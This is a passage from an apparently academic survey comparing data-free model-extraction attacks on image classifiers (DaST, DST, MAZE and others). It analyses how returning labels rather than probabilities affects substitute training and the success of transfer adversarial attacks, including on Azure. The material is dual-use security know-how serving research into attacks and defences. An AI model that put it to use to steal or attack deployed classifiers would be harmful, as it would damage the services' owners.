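The attacker now knows that moving this way makes the victim less confident in class 1, and roughly how quickly. In the label-based setting, the victim returns class 1 both times, so the class 1 entry in the one-hot vector stays at 1 and the estimated slope is zero. If the step crosses a boundary, the entry drops from 1 to 0 and the estimated slope is −100, or −1,000 with a step of 0.001. The size of that slope depends on the attacker's choice of step, not on how quickly the victim's confidence changes.

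The estimate must point in the right direction, even if it is inaccurate. Truong and colleagues used a single random direction per image, so their estimate was almost always far from the true gradient, but it still pointed towards more disagreement. The substitute reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%. Labels usually provide no slope from the victim, so they don't give even the direction.

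Gradient estimation also uses up queries. With its default settings, MAZE makes 2,048 queries per training round, and 69% of them go towards estimating the generator's gradient. Using one direction instead of ten reduces that share to 29%. Truong and colleagues found that DFME needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction, compared with 20 million with ten.

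Kariyappa and colleagues repeated their attack, MAZE, with the victim's true gradients to measure how much estimating them reduced the substitute's accuracy. True gradients improved accuracy by 3.8% on average with reduced query budgets, and hardly at all with 30 million queries. MAZE's results may be hard to reproduce, though. Its substitute reached 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Truong and colleagues reached at most 45.6% with their own version, against a different victim.

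Kariyappa and colleagues suggest returning only labels as a defence against MAZE, but note that this would make gradient estimation harder, not necessarily impossible. An attacker could, for instance, send many noisy copies of an image and count how often each label comes back. The counts shift gradually as the image changes, so the attacker can estimate the gradient from them. But with 100 copies at each of two points, each estimate takes 200 queries instead of two.

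### DST's loss on distances between outputs

DST adds a second term to the KL divergence. For each batch of synthetic images, Wang and colleagues calculate the Euclidean distance between the victim's outputs for every pair of images. They do the same for the substitute and penalise the mean squared difference between the two sets of distances. This term is meant to make the substitute copy how the victim's outputs relate to one another, as well as each output separately. The generator trains on the same loss with its sign reversed.

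Labels remove most of the detail from these distances. The distance between two one-hot vectors is 0 if they are identical and √2 (about 1.41) if they differ. Suppose the victim gives a third image, C, the probabilities (0.45, 0.50, 0.05).

| Pair of images | Distance between probabilities | Distance between labels |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.58 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.14 | 1.41 |

The victim's outputs for A and C are much closer together than its outputs for A and B, but the labels reverse this order. A substitute that matches the label distances has to treat A and B as identical and A and C as completely different. The distances also add no information to the labels. DST uses batches of 500 images, which gives 124,750 pairs, but the 500 labels determine every distance. Distances between probability vectors also add no information to the vectors, but they preserve the gradations in them.

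The results only partly support the expectation that the distance term helps more when the victim returns probabilities. On MNIST, adding the term raised untargeted success by 10.33 points with probabilities and 6.18 points with labels. On CIFAR-100, it helped more with labels, raising success by 6.01 points, compared with 3.45 points with probabilities. Targeted attacks followed the same pattern, with gains of 14.19 points with probabilities and 2.63 with labels on MNIST, and 2.99 and 5.28 points on CIFAR-100. Even the coarse distances computed from labels may help by pushing apart images that the victim puts in different classes, which could matter more when there are a hundred classes. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

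### Training methods for labels

An attacker who sees only labels can still get a gradient for the generator from the substitute. The loss depends on the disagreement between the two models' outputs. When a small change to an image leaves the victim's label unchanged, any change in the loss comes from the substitute, whose gradients the attacker can compute exactly. The attacker can use these gradients to make the substitute less likely to give the victim's current label, but not to find where the victim's label would change.

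DaST relies on this kind of gradient. Zhou and colleagues train the generator with the loss

L_G = exp(−D) + 0.2 · L_C

where D is the disagreement between the two models and L_C is the class penalty, which they calculate from the substitute's output. The first term falls from 1 towards 0 as disagreement grows. The weakness of this approach is that an untrained substitute knows almost nothing about the victim, so its gradients are a poor guide early in training. When Zhang and colleagues retrained DaST, the losses of both networks oscillated sharply and the substitute's accuracy stayed at around 10%.

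Zhang and colleagues train the generator to match assigned classes rather than to find disagreement. They give each synthetic image a random class and train the generator until the substitute classifies the image as that class. An extra term keeps the classes balanced. Training the generator needs no queries to the victim, so the whole query budget is available for training the substitute.

After the victim responds, an image's loss counts twice if the substitute and the victim give it different labels. Suppose the victim's probabilities are those of image A, so it chooses class 1. A substitute that outputs (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) gets the extra weight because it chooses class 2, although its probabilities are close to the victim's. A substitute that outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) gets none because it also chooses class 1. The rule therefore gives extra weight to errors in the position of the decision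 boundary, which labels can reveal, but not to errors in confidence, which labels can't reveal.

Another term gives extra weight to images whose adversarial versions receive the same label from both models. This takes an additional query for each image. Zhang and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured the attack success rate:

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
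| Full method | 77.13% | 99.26% | 94.36% |
| Without class balancing | 72.45% | 93.78% | 90.16% |
| Without extra weight for disagreement | 73.69% | 96.02% | 91.58% |
| Without extra weight for matching adversarial labels | 74.06% | 97.34% | 90.12% |

All three parts helped, but balancing the classes mattered most on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The choice of images to query can matter at least as much as how the substitute learns from the responses.

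DisGUIDE (Rosenthal et al., 2023) trains two substitutes so that it doesn't need the victim's gradients. Its generator is trained to produce images on which the two substitutes disagree, and the attacker can compute the gradient of this disagreement exactly because both models are the attacker's own. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes DisGUIDE as an extension of MAZE that adds losses for disagreement and diversity. According to *MisGUIDE* (2024), MAZE and DFME assume access to the full probability vector, while DisGUIDE also works when the victim returns only labels.

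A label is put to good use on an image where two substitutes disagree. If one predicts class 1 and the other class 2, at least one must be wrong, so the victim's label is certain to correct an error. When both substitutes make the same mistake, however, they agree, and the generator is not rewarded for producing that image. The diversity loss may reduce this problem by spreading the queries more widely.

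*KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) develops the two-substitute approach further. It uses the generator mainly to produce a balanced mix of classes, then alters each image directly. Over several small steps, it follows the sign of a gradient to move the image into a region where the two substitutes disagree, much as BIM moves an image across a decision boundary. The published formula adds the gradient of the similarity between the two outputs, which would make them more alike, but the paper's description makes clear that the goal is to make them differ.

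Both substitutes then train on the victim's labels with cross-entropy. An additional loss discourages them from ranking the other classes in the same way, by pushing their logits for those classes towards a right angle. Unlike probabilities, labels don't show how the victim ranks these classes, so the substitutes can rank them differently and still match the labels. Yang and colleagues reason that an adversarial example that fools two quite different substitutes is more likely to fool the victim.

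The tests suggest that finding difficult images helps far more than making the substitutes different. For targeted attacks on a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the basic method succeeded 49.00% of the time. Adding only the loss that separates the substitutes raised this to 55.44%, adding only the difficult images raised it to 93.74%, and adding both raised it to 95.44%. The full method also beat DFME in every reported test, even though DFME had access to probabilities.

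A label-based attacker can also reuse old responses. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* trains each member of a group of substitutes on new images and then on a random sample of earlier ones, using their stored labels. This requires no extra queries and helps prevent the substitutes from forgetting what they learned as the generator's images change. The technique also works with probabilities, and in MAZE it improved the substitute's accuracy by an average of 7.3%.

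### When probabilities add little

Probabilities add the least information beyond labels when the victim is nearly certain about almost every query. For image B, training on the probabilities pushed the substitute's logits in almost the same direction as training on the label. Near-certainty also makes gradients harder to estimate. A small change in the logit for class 1 changes that class's probability about 13 times less at 0.98 than at 0.55, so a slope that is easy to measure for image A may be very small for image B.

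An attacker may still be able to recover some of the detail. Truong and colleagues describe a standard remedy from knowledge distillation, which is to divide the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. An attacker can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. With τ = 5, the probabilities for B become (0.56, 0.22, 0.22). This gives the less likely classes more influence on training, but the attacker still can't tell which of them is the runner-up, because the victim gave both 0.01.

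Rounding can remove all the detail that probabilities add to a label. If a victim's true output is (0.9996, 0.0003, 0.0001) and the service rounds to two decimal places, the attacker receives (1.00, 0.00, 0.00), which gives the same information as the label. The attacker also can't recover the logits, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The attacker queries the victim with synthetic images, so the victim's confidence on ordinary photographs isn't enough to determine how much information labels lose. A generator trained to produce disagreement between the victim and the substitute may find many images on which the victim has low confidence. One trained to produce clear examples of each class may yield mostly images like B, so labels would lose less. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues got similar success rates with labels and with probabilities.

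More informative responses can also lead to a worse substitute. When Zhou and colleagues attacked the digit classifier on Azure, the substitute trained on probabilities reached 79.35% accuracy, compared with 90.75% for the one trained on labels, which also had the higher attack success rate. The attack success rate levelled off after 2 million queries with probabilities and 20 million with labels. They attribute this to overfitting, since the victim was very simple. The substitute trained on probabilities may have learned details of the victim's outputs on synthetic images, and those details didn't carry over to real digits.

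Poorly matched queries may have a similar effect. In a model extraction test in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, the queries came from a distribution very different from that of the victim's training data. The victim was 85.72% accurate, while the copy reached 34.69% when trained on probabilities and 36.32% when trained on labels. The gap is small and comes from one experiment, so the result is stronger evidence that probabilities did not help than that labels were better.

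Finally, some defences alter the probabilities to mislead anyone training a copy. *FlowGuard* notes that these defences don't prevent extraction from labels. If a defence changes only the probabilities, an attacker may do better by using the top class alone. The defence in *Caliber* also changes some of the labels it returns to suspicious accounts, except at its mildest settings.

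## How much the output type changes the measured success rate

Substitutes trained on labels usually have lower attack success rates than those trained on probabilities. The gap ranges from under 1 percentage point to more than 40, and in some tests labels do better. The best evidence comes from paired tests, in which one group of researchers uses the same method to attack the same victim in both settings and scores the results by the same rule. However, the training loss often changes along with the output type.

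### Large gaps in the early tests

Zhou and colleagues ran DaST in both settings against a small convolutional network trained on MNIST and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The success rates were:

| Attack | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, labels | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 69.76% | 35.74% | 39.63% | 22.65% |
| Untargeted BIM | 96.36% | 64.61% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
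| Untargeted PGD | 53.99% | 23.22% | 29.10% | 17.80% |
| Untargeted C&W | 27.35% | 18.16% | 13.52% | 10.34% |
| Targeted FGSM | 20.45% | 13.10% | 6.69% | 7.32% |
| Targeted BIM | 57.22% | 29.18% | 20.22% | 15.26% |
| Targeted PGD | 47.57% | 19.25% | 14.09% | 8.32% |
| Targeted C&W | 23.80% | 12.31% | 26.53% | 19.78% |

With untargeted BIM, switching from probabilities to labels lowered the success rate by about 32 percentage points on MNIST and 31 on CIFAR-10. That was a third of the successes on MNIST and more than half on CIFAR-10. The average perturbation was almost the same size with both output types, so it can't explain the drop.

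Labels did better than probabilities in only one of the 16 pairs, targeted FGSM on CIFAR-10, and the 0.63-point difference is within sampling error for a test set of 10,000 images. The MNIST figure of 20.45% for targeted FGSM is probably a copying error. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues give 23.93% for the same substitute and 20.45% for a smaller one, so the true gap is probably about 11 points instead of 7.

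The output type also affects how often DaST beats its baseline, a substitute trained on the victim's training set. DaST scored higher in 14 of the 16 tests with probabilities, but in only three with labels.

Wang and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison for DDG+AST. They tested six ways of training a substitute against nine victims, using untargeted and targeted PGD. Scores were lower with labels in 106 of the 108 pairs. The two exceptions were targeted attacks that scored under 13% in both settings. The largest gap, 42.63 points, came from a targeted DDG+AST attack on a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, which scored 64.46% with probabilities and 21.83% with labels. For untargeted attacks, DDG+AST scored:

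| Victim | Probabilities | Labels | Labels as a share of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AlexNet | 66.31% | 31.74% | 48% |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 62.84% | 32.70% | 52% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 70.27% | 40.96% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 55.76% | 29.44% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 42.31% | 26.92% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.82% | 23.38% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 35.48% | 23.48% | 66% |
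| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 39.29% | 27.88% | 71% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.28% | 28.31% | 83% |

Using labels instead of probabilities lowers the success rate least on the datasets with the most classes. This is surprising, because a label leaves out more of the victim's output when there are a hundred classes than when there are ten. One possible reason is that substitutes for these harder datasets are weak even with probabilities, so their success rate has less room to fall. DDG+AST also used different substitute architectures for different datasets, which could have affected the pattern. However, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with DST, which started from a ResNet-34 substitute for every dataset. With labels, its untargeted success rate fell from 70.48% to 36.22% on MNIST, but only from 31.39% to 25.83% on CIFAR-100.

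The gap also depends on the white-box attack. Wang and colleagues (2021) used several attacks on one pair of DDG+AST substitutes for an AlexNet trained on MNIST. FGSM scored 57.35% with probabilities and 33.10% with labels, a gap of 24 points. BIM scored higher than FGSM with probabilities (68.45%) but lower with labels (29.58%), a gap of 39 points. BIM follows the substitute's gradients over many steps, so its success rate may fall more when those gradients differ from the victim's. However, FGSM had the slightly larger gap in DaST's untargeted tests on MNIST.

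The choice of substitute model has a smaller effect. In untargeted DDG+AST attacks on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the gap in success rate between probability and label outputs was about 15 points with a VGG-13 substitute and 22 with a ResNet-18.

### Changes in rank

The order of competing methods mostly stays the same when the output type changes. DDG+AST ranked first in 34 of the 36 combinations of victim, goal and output type that Wang and colleagues (2021) tested. Knockoff Nets, which trains on real images, ranked first in the other two.

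In untargeted attacks on the VGG-16 trained on MNIST, DDG+AST had a success rate of 62.84% with probabilities, compared with 58.38% for Knockoff. With labels, Knockoff reached 33.18% and DDG+AST 32.70%. This difference of 0.48 points is smaller than the sampling error, so the label result is best read as a tie. An advantage of more than 4 points can therefore disappear when the victim returns less information.

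The opposite happened in targeted attacks on the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Knockoff succeeded slightly more often than DDG+AST with probabilities (22.37% vs. 21.44%) but less often with labels (9.52% vs. 16.26%). The first gap could be chance, but the second, at almost 7 points, is less likely to be.

The other methods changed rank more often. Switching the output type reversed the order of Knockoff and DaST in four of the nine untargeted comparisons. Against the AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, Knockoff narrowly led DaST with probability outputs, by 50.93% to 50.28%, but DaST led with label outputs, by 25.18% to 20.16%.

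The output type can also change how much part of a method seems to contribute. On MNIST, the part of the DDG+AST generator that controls the class of each image added 19.76 points to the untargeted success rate with probabilities, but only 7.01 with labels. Training on adversarial examples added about 3.5 points in both settings. Testing only with probabilities would therefore overstate how much controlling the class helps an attacker who sees only labels.

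### Methods with small gaps

Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap for their own method on CIFAR-10. With 250,000 queries, untargeted PGD succeeded 99.02% of the time with probabilities and 99.41% with labels. Their other results were less uniform:

| Test | Probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted FGSM | 83.89% | 86.13% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted BIM | 73.93% | 76.95% |
| SVHN, untargeted BIM | 76.37% | 76.37% |
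| MNIST, untargeted PGD | 80.76% | 87.89% |
| MNIST, targeted BIM | 36.82% | 28.71% |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted BIM | 94.53% | 91.31% |
| CIFAR-100, targeted BIM | 56.15% | 46.88% |

Nearly all of these scores are whole multiples of 1/1,024, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues tested 1,024 images each time. If so, the difference between 99.02% and 99.41% is four images. The margin of error for a score near 75% is about ±2.7 points, so the 3-point lead for labels in targeted BIM on CIFAR-10 could also be due to chance. The larger differences on MNIST and CIFAR-100 are probably too big to come from the choice of images alone, but they could reflect variation between training runs.

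A success rate near 100% leaves little room for a difference between output types. This limit may have reduced the measured difference on CIFAR-100, where success rates with probability outputs were about 3 points higher in untargeted BIM and 9 points higher in targeted BIM. It can't explain the results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where probability outputs had no clear advantage even in tests with success rates well below 100%.

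Shi and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 and got much lower success rates than Zhang and colleagues had. With 150,000 queries, untargeted BIM succeeded 56.83% of the time with probabilities and 55.43% with labels. The gap was still small, even though neither rate was near 100%. It was larger for targeted PGD, which succeeded 27.9% of the time with probabilities and 22.5% with labels.

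Sun, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (2022), also found small gaps. They attacked the same nine combinations of dataset and architecture as Wang and colleagues (2021). Their generator learns from 4,000 real images of unrelated subjects, so the method is not strictly data-free. When those images showed places (or Japanese characters, for MNIST), the success rate of untargeted PGD was 0.9 to 5 points lower with labels than with probabilities. Against the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, for example, it was 77.54% with probabilities and 75.00% with labels. The gaps for targeted attacks were usually a little larger, and reached 12 points against a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST.

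Their training loss may be part of the reason. The substitute trains with cross-entropy on the victim's labels in the label-based setting, and the probability-based setting adds a second term for the difference between the two models' outputs. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding probabilities to labels, whereas DaST replaces one loss with another.

The loss can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also shrank as the query images improved. On CIFAR-10, a basic version of Sun and colleagues' generator gave untargeted success rates of 18.60% with probabilities and 10.16% with labels, so the label rate was 55% of the probability rate. Adding the extra images to the generator's training raised the rates to 28.59% and 24.73%, and the label rate was then 86% of the probability rate. With the full method, it was 97%. The full method also pushes synthetic images towards the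 substitute's decision boundary, where a label can show whether the boundary is in the right place.

A strong method can still have a large gap, though. Among the most recent paired tests are those of Shi and colleagues (2025), who pre-train their substitute on pictures from a diffusion model. Their results on CIFAR-10 with 150,000 queries were:

| Attack | Probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 63.95% | 63.54% |
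| Untargeted BIM | 98.68% | 70.79% |
| Untargeted PGD | 98.63% | 66.78% |
| Targeted FGSM | 17.27% | 15.78% |
| Targeted BIM | 88.71% | 70.72% |
| Targeted PGD | 85.85% | 66.87% |

The output type made almost no difference to the success rate of FGSM but changed that of untargeted PGD by 32 points. If only FGSM had been tested, labels would have seemed nearly as good as probabilities.

Shi and colleagues' probability scores for CIFAR-100 are too unreliable to use. For three methods, including their own, 17 of the 18 scores are exactly 1.00 point higher than the corresponding CIFAR-10 scores. Separate experiments would almost never produce that pattern.

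### Labels ahead on Azure

The clearest reversals come from the example digit classifier on Microsoft Azure. Zhou and colleagues got higher scores with labels in all six of their tests there, and the difference was much larger for targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues (2022) later found the same pattern with DST. When Zhang and colleagues tested older methods on the service with only 10,000 queries, probabilities did better:

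| Method and attack | Training queries | Probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST, untargeted BIM | Millions | 96.42% | 98.35% |
| DaST, targeted BIM | Millions | 50.21% | 71.15% |
| DST, untargeted PGD | Millions | 95.02% | 96.44% |
| DST, targeted PGD | Millions | 56.39% | 75.90% |
| DaST, untargeted BIM | 10,000 | 78.91% | 74.16% |
| DFME, untargeted BIM | 10,000 | 88.66% | 84.26% |

Perturbation size doesn't explain DaST's 21-point difference in targeted BIM. The average perturbation was smaller with labels, at 4.56 compared with 4.90.

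Other methods showed the same reversal. Wang and colleagues (2022) tested six methods on Azure, and labels gave higher success rates in nine of the 12 comparisons, including five of the six targeted ones. For DaST with targeted PGD, they measured 52.18% with probabilities and 68.85% with labels. Wang and colleagues (2021) also list DaST scores for Azure, but these match Zhou and colleagues' PGD results exactly, so they don't count as a replication. Their other scores add some support. For example, targeted DDG+AST succeeded 57.92% of the time with probabilities and 69.81% with labels.

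The ranking of the methods also changed on Azure. In untargeted attacks, MAZE ranked second of the six with probabilities, at 93.95%, but fell to fourth with labels, at 93.18%, as DaST and DDG+AST overtook it. This fits MAZE's design, which estimates gradients from changes in the victim's probabilities. However, the top four methods were less than 4 percentage points apart in each setting, and Wang and colleagues (2022) don't report how much the scores varied between runs.

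An attacker who receives probabilities can keep only the top class and train exactly as they would with labels, so these reversals can't mean that probabilities are inherently worse for an attacker. If labels produce a better substitute, either the probability-based method is making poor use of the extra information or the difference is due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation, overfitting to a very simple victim, fits their substitutes' accuracy on real digits. The probability-based substitute was less accurate than the label-based one on Azure, but almost 14 points more accurate on their own MNIST victim (97.82% compared with 83.95%). Low accuracy on real digits doesn't prove overfitting, however, because a substitute that had failed to learn from the synthetic images would also be inaccurate. To tell the two apart, Zhou and colleagues would need to compare the substitute with the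 victim on new synthetic images as well as real ones, because an overfitted substitute would match the victim much better on the training images than on new ones.

The victim's simplicity makes the result stranger. Its accuracy of about 92% is typical of a linear classifier on MNIST. In a linear classifier, the difference between any two logits is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values plus a constant, so exact probabilities for 785 suitably varied images are enough to solve for all 785 unknowns. If the victim was linear, and rounding did not remove the information, millions of probability vectors contained far more than the attacker needed, and the problem would lie in the training method.

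DaST uses a different loss in each setting, and a poorly chosen loss for probabilities may also have contributed to its result. Switching losses can't explain DST's result, though, because DST uses KL divergence in both settings and its targeted success rate was still almost 20 points higher with labels.

### Query budget and convergence

The query budget affects the comparison because label-based training can take longer to converge. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on Azure, DaST needed about ten times as many queries with labels as with probabilities before its success rate levelled off. If both runs had stopped at 2 million queries, when the probability-based run levelled off, the label-based run would not yet have converged.

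The query budget may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found the usual advantage for probabilities on Azure. Their budget of 10,000 queries was far smaller than either DaST run had needed to level off, and DaST did about 5 points better with probabilities in all three untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues didn't report targeted attacks on Azure, where the other papers found the largest advantage for labels, so the two sets of results only partly overlap. Their own method reached 100% with both labels and probabilities under BIM, so that result can't show which output type works better.

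More queries don't always narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues also ran DaST, DFME and another data-free method on MNIST with two budgets. With 20,000 queries, probabilities led by at most about 5 points in untargeted attacks. With 10 million, they led by 19 to 21 points. With untargeted BIM, for example, DaST's scores were:

| Training queries | Probabilities | Labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 29.56% | 27.45% | 2.11 points |
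| 10 million | 58.55% | 38.58% | 19.97 points |

The gap was probably small because neither substitute had learned much after 20,000 queries. It can widen as the probability-based substitute improves, then narrow if the label-based one catches up. A small gap can therefore appear early or late in training, so a comparison at a single query budget is hard to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues report 18 pairs at 10 million queries, covering MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. All 18 gaps are between 19.0 and 21.3 points, although the scores range from about 34% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the gap is nearly the same across such different methods and attacks. With untargeted FGSM on MNIST, label-based DFME scored lower after 10 million queries (37.20%) than after 20,000 (50.14%). DFME was designed for probabilities, and they had to adapt it to labels using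 DaST's framework, so its label scores may partly reflect that adaptation.

Sun and colleagues plotted untargeted success rates against training iterations in both settings, giving DaST their own generator to make the comparison fairer. In most cases, the success rates of DaST and Knockoff stopped rising steadily while their queries remained relatively far from the decision boundary. The queries from Sun and colleagues' method stayed closer to the boundary, and its success rate continued to improve. Once a method has stalled, more queries of the same kind are unlikely to close the gap.

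The large gap that Shi and colleagues found between label and probability outputs may close with more queries. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, their untargeted BIM success rate rose from 68.79% with 10,000 queries to 99.32% with 200,000. They don't state the output type, but it was probably labels, because the substitute's final accuracy was 87.8%, below the 88.8% they report for probabilities with only 5,000 queries. If so, the label-based success rate rose from 70.79% to 99.32% between 150,000 and 200,000 queries. That jump would be surprising, and the two tests may have differed in some other way. Testing both output types at the same query budgets, across the full range, would show whether the gap closes.

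*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) attacked a model on Azure using only labels. With 20,000 queries, its substitute model was about as accurate as one that an earlier method, DFTA, trained with 100,000. DaST's 20 million queries are therefore a poor guide to how many a label-based attack needs today, though this result is for accuracy, not attack success.

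### The victim's confidence

A victim that is nearly certain about most of the training queries could also produce a small gap, which may partly explain Zhang and colleagues' results. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a small gap can have other causes. Their generator moves images towards the substitute's decision boundary, where the substitute is less certain. If the victim is also less certain there, probabilities should reveal more than labels, yet the gap for untargeted PGD was at most 5 points. Labels may work well near the boundary because each one shows which side of the victim's boundary an image is on.

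Neither paper reports the victim's confidence on the training queries, so these explanations are untested. Reporting the average probability of the victim's top class would be a useful start. A more direct test would be to divide the victim's logits by different temperatures before the softmax. This changes the victim's confidence but not its labels, so the label-based attack would be unaffected apart from variation between runs. If confidence causes the gap, the probability-based success rate should change with the temperature.

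## Why many comparisons use probability outputs

Papers on data-free attacks differ in which output type they use for their main results. For DDG+AST, Wang and colleagues (2021) printed a full table for each setting and reported both kinds of score in all their other tests. For DST, Wang and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on probabilities. Some later papers emphasize labels instead. Yang and colleagues (2025) ran their own attack only on labels, and Shi and colleagues (2025) put their probability-based success rates in an appendix.

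### What DST reports

DST uses probability outputs in its main comparison, which covers six methods on four datasets, and in its tests of different white-box attacks and substitute architectures. It reports label-based scores only for the Azure tests and for an ablation that adds the parts of the method one at a time on MNIST and CIFAR-100. The paper therefore has no label-based scores for CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, and its only label-based comparison with rival methods is on Azure.

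The phrase "for a fair comparison" in the main table's caption refers to the shared white-box attack (PGD) and the shared substitute architecture (ResNet-34), not to the use of probabilities. The Azure table's caption has the same phrase, and that table gives scores for both output types, so the phrase can't explain a choice between them.

Probabilities also fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' (2022) argument that a truly data-free attacker shouldn't know how many classes the victim has. A full probability vector has one entry per class, so the first response reveals the number. An attacker who receives only labels has to infer it from them.

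The output type also matters for the claim that DST needs fewer queries. The table of query counts on Azure doesn't specify the output type, but its success rates for the four data-free substitute methods are identical to the probability-based ones elsewhere in the paper. It lists 9 million training queries for DST and 20 million for DaST. Zhou and colleagues needed 20 million queries for DaST with labels but only 2 million with probabilities. If the table pairs a probability-based success rate with a label-based query count, DST's apparent saving over DaST may not exist.

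Wang and colleagues (2022) give no explicit reason for preferring probabilities. Several reasons are plausible, and other papers state some of them.

### Methods and losses designed for one output type

One likely reason is that some methods, including MAZE, a competitor of DST, need probabilities to estimate gradients. When researchers adapt such a method to labels, as Zhang and colleagues did with DFME, the adaptation may be responsible for a low score, not the original attack. With probabilities, every method in the table can run as designed.

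This is a good reason to test MAZE with probabilities, but a weak reason to omit label-based tests. DaST, DDG+AST and DST work with labels, so a label-based table could include them and leave MAZE's row empty. DST's Azure table includes label-based scores for MAZE, with no explanation of how MAZE obtained its gradients.

A similar argument applies to losses that use the structure of the victim's outputs, such as DST's loss on the distances between them. Probabilities give such a loss the detail it was meant to use, although DST's loss helped more with labels on CIFAR-100.

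Other losses make sense only with labels. In KOEnsAttack, Yang and colleagues train two substitutes to rank the non-target classes differently, and both can still match the victim's labels. A probability vector fixes the ranking, so if the substitutes ranked the classes differently, at least one of them would not match the victim. A benchmark that used only probabilities would therefore disadvantage this method, just as a label-only benchmark disadvantages MAZE.

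### The spread between methods

Probabilities usually produce higher success rates, which could make it easier to tell methods apart. No paper here gives this as its reason, but the DDG+AST tables allow a test. The figures below are the differences, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest untargeted success rates:

| Comparison | Probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 victim, all six methods | 38.88 | 18.40 |
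| MNIST, ResNet-18 victim, four methods | 10.65 | 11.96 |
| Average over nine victims, all six methods | 24.35 | 16.34 |
| Average over nine victims, four methods | 11.77 | 10.11 |

Across all six methods, success rates were more spread out with probabilities than with labels for every victim. Two of the six are simple baselines that train a substitute directly on the victim's training data or on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, and most of the extra spread comes from how far these two fall behind the others. Among the other four (Papernot and colleagues' method, Knockoff, DaST and DDG+AST), probabilities gave the wider spread for six of the nine victims in untargeted attacks and five of the nine in targeted ones. Probabilities therefore make it easier to see that a published attack beats a simple baseline, but hardly easier to rank the published attacks.

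Zhang and colleagues' results show even less difference between the two output types. For untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, the best and worst of the six methods they compare are 71.55 points apart in attack success rate with probabilities and 72.42 with labels. Without their own method, which is far ahead of the rest, the gaps are 13.22 and 13.52 points.

A wider spread in scores is also useful only if the scores don't become noisier. If using probability outputs doubled both the gap between two methods and the variation between training runs, a researcher would need as many runs as with labels to tell which method was better. Neither DDG+AST nor DST reports that variation.

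The argument for probability outputs can reverse once success rates approach 100%. In label-based tests against a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured untargeted PGD success rates of 99.14%, 99.60% and 99.78% for the three best methods. Probability outputs could hardly separate these methods further. Harder tests show larger differences, as in targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, where KOEnsAttack scored 15.22% and no other method reached 3%. Higher scores were helpful in 2021, when many methods scored below 40%, but label outputs are now more informative for comparing strong methods on easy datasets.

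### Continuity and cost

Researchers may also use probabilities so that readers can follow a method's progress from one paper to the next. But the DaST and DDG+AST papers include scores for both labels and probabilities, so readers could have followed progress with labels too.

Wang and colleagues (2022) also could not reuse the older scores, because DST used a different default substitute. DDG+AST's untargeted success rate against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 is 42.31% in the 2021 paper and 53.91% in the 2022 one. DaST's score against an AlexNet trained on MNIST rises from 58.86% to 63.34%. Since the older methods needed new results, Wang and colleagues could have produced those results with either output type.

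A simpler explanation may be the amount of testing required. DST's main table alone has 108 scores, each an average of ten tests. Adding a second output type would have doubled the number of scores and enlarged the other tables too. This is a practical reason to use only one output type, but not a reason to choose probabilities over labels.

### Estimating a stronger attacker

Someone who wants to know how vulnerable a classifier could be has reason to assume that the attacker can see its probabilities. *ADS-C* says that when a service exposes probabilities, attackers who train on them are the strongest and most common kind. The paper's defence targets these attackers because a label reveals no more than any equally accurate labelling service would.

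However, a success rate measures the result of one training method, and another method might use the same responses better. An attacker who receives probabilities can keep only the top class and train on labels instead. Where labels did better, as on Azure, the probability-based score therefore understated what that attacker could have achieved, and the higher of the two scores is the better estimate.

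A real attacker could train both substitutes and test adversarial examples from each on the victim to see which works better. With a gap as large as DST's in targeted attacks on Azure, almost 20 points, about a hundred trial images per substitute would usually identify the better one. These trials would add very few queries to the millions used for training.

### What deployed services return

The main argument for using labels is realism. Yang and colleagues call label-only access "the most realistic scenario", and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a challenging and practical task. Neither paper gives evidence about how many services return only labels.

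Papers on defences give a more mixed picture, though they state assumptions about attackers and services rather than survey the market. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, assume that an image-labelling service returns either one class or a probability for every class, and name Google Cloud Vision as an example of a paid service. They add that returning only the class lowers the risk of theft. *Model-Guardian* (2025) assumes that the service returns probabilities "for user-friendliness". *Caliber* (August 2026) says that specialised classifiers normally return scores, but cites no provider's documentation for this.

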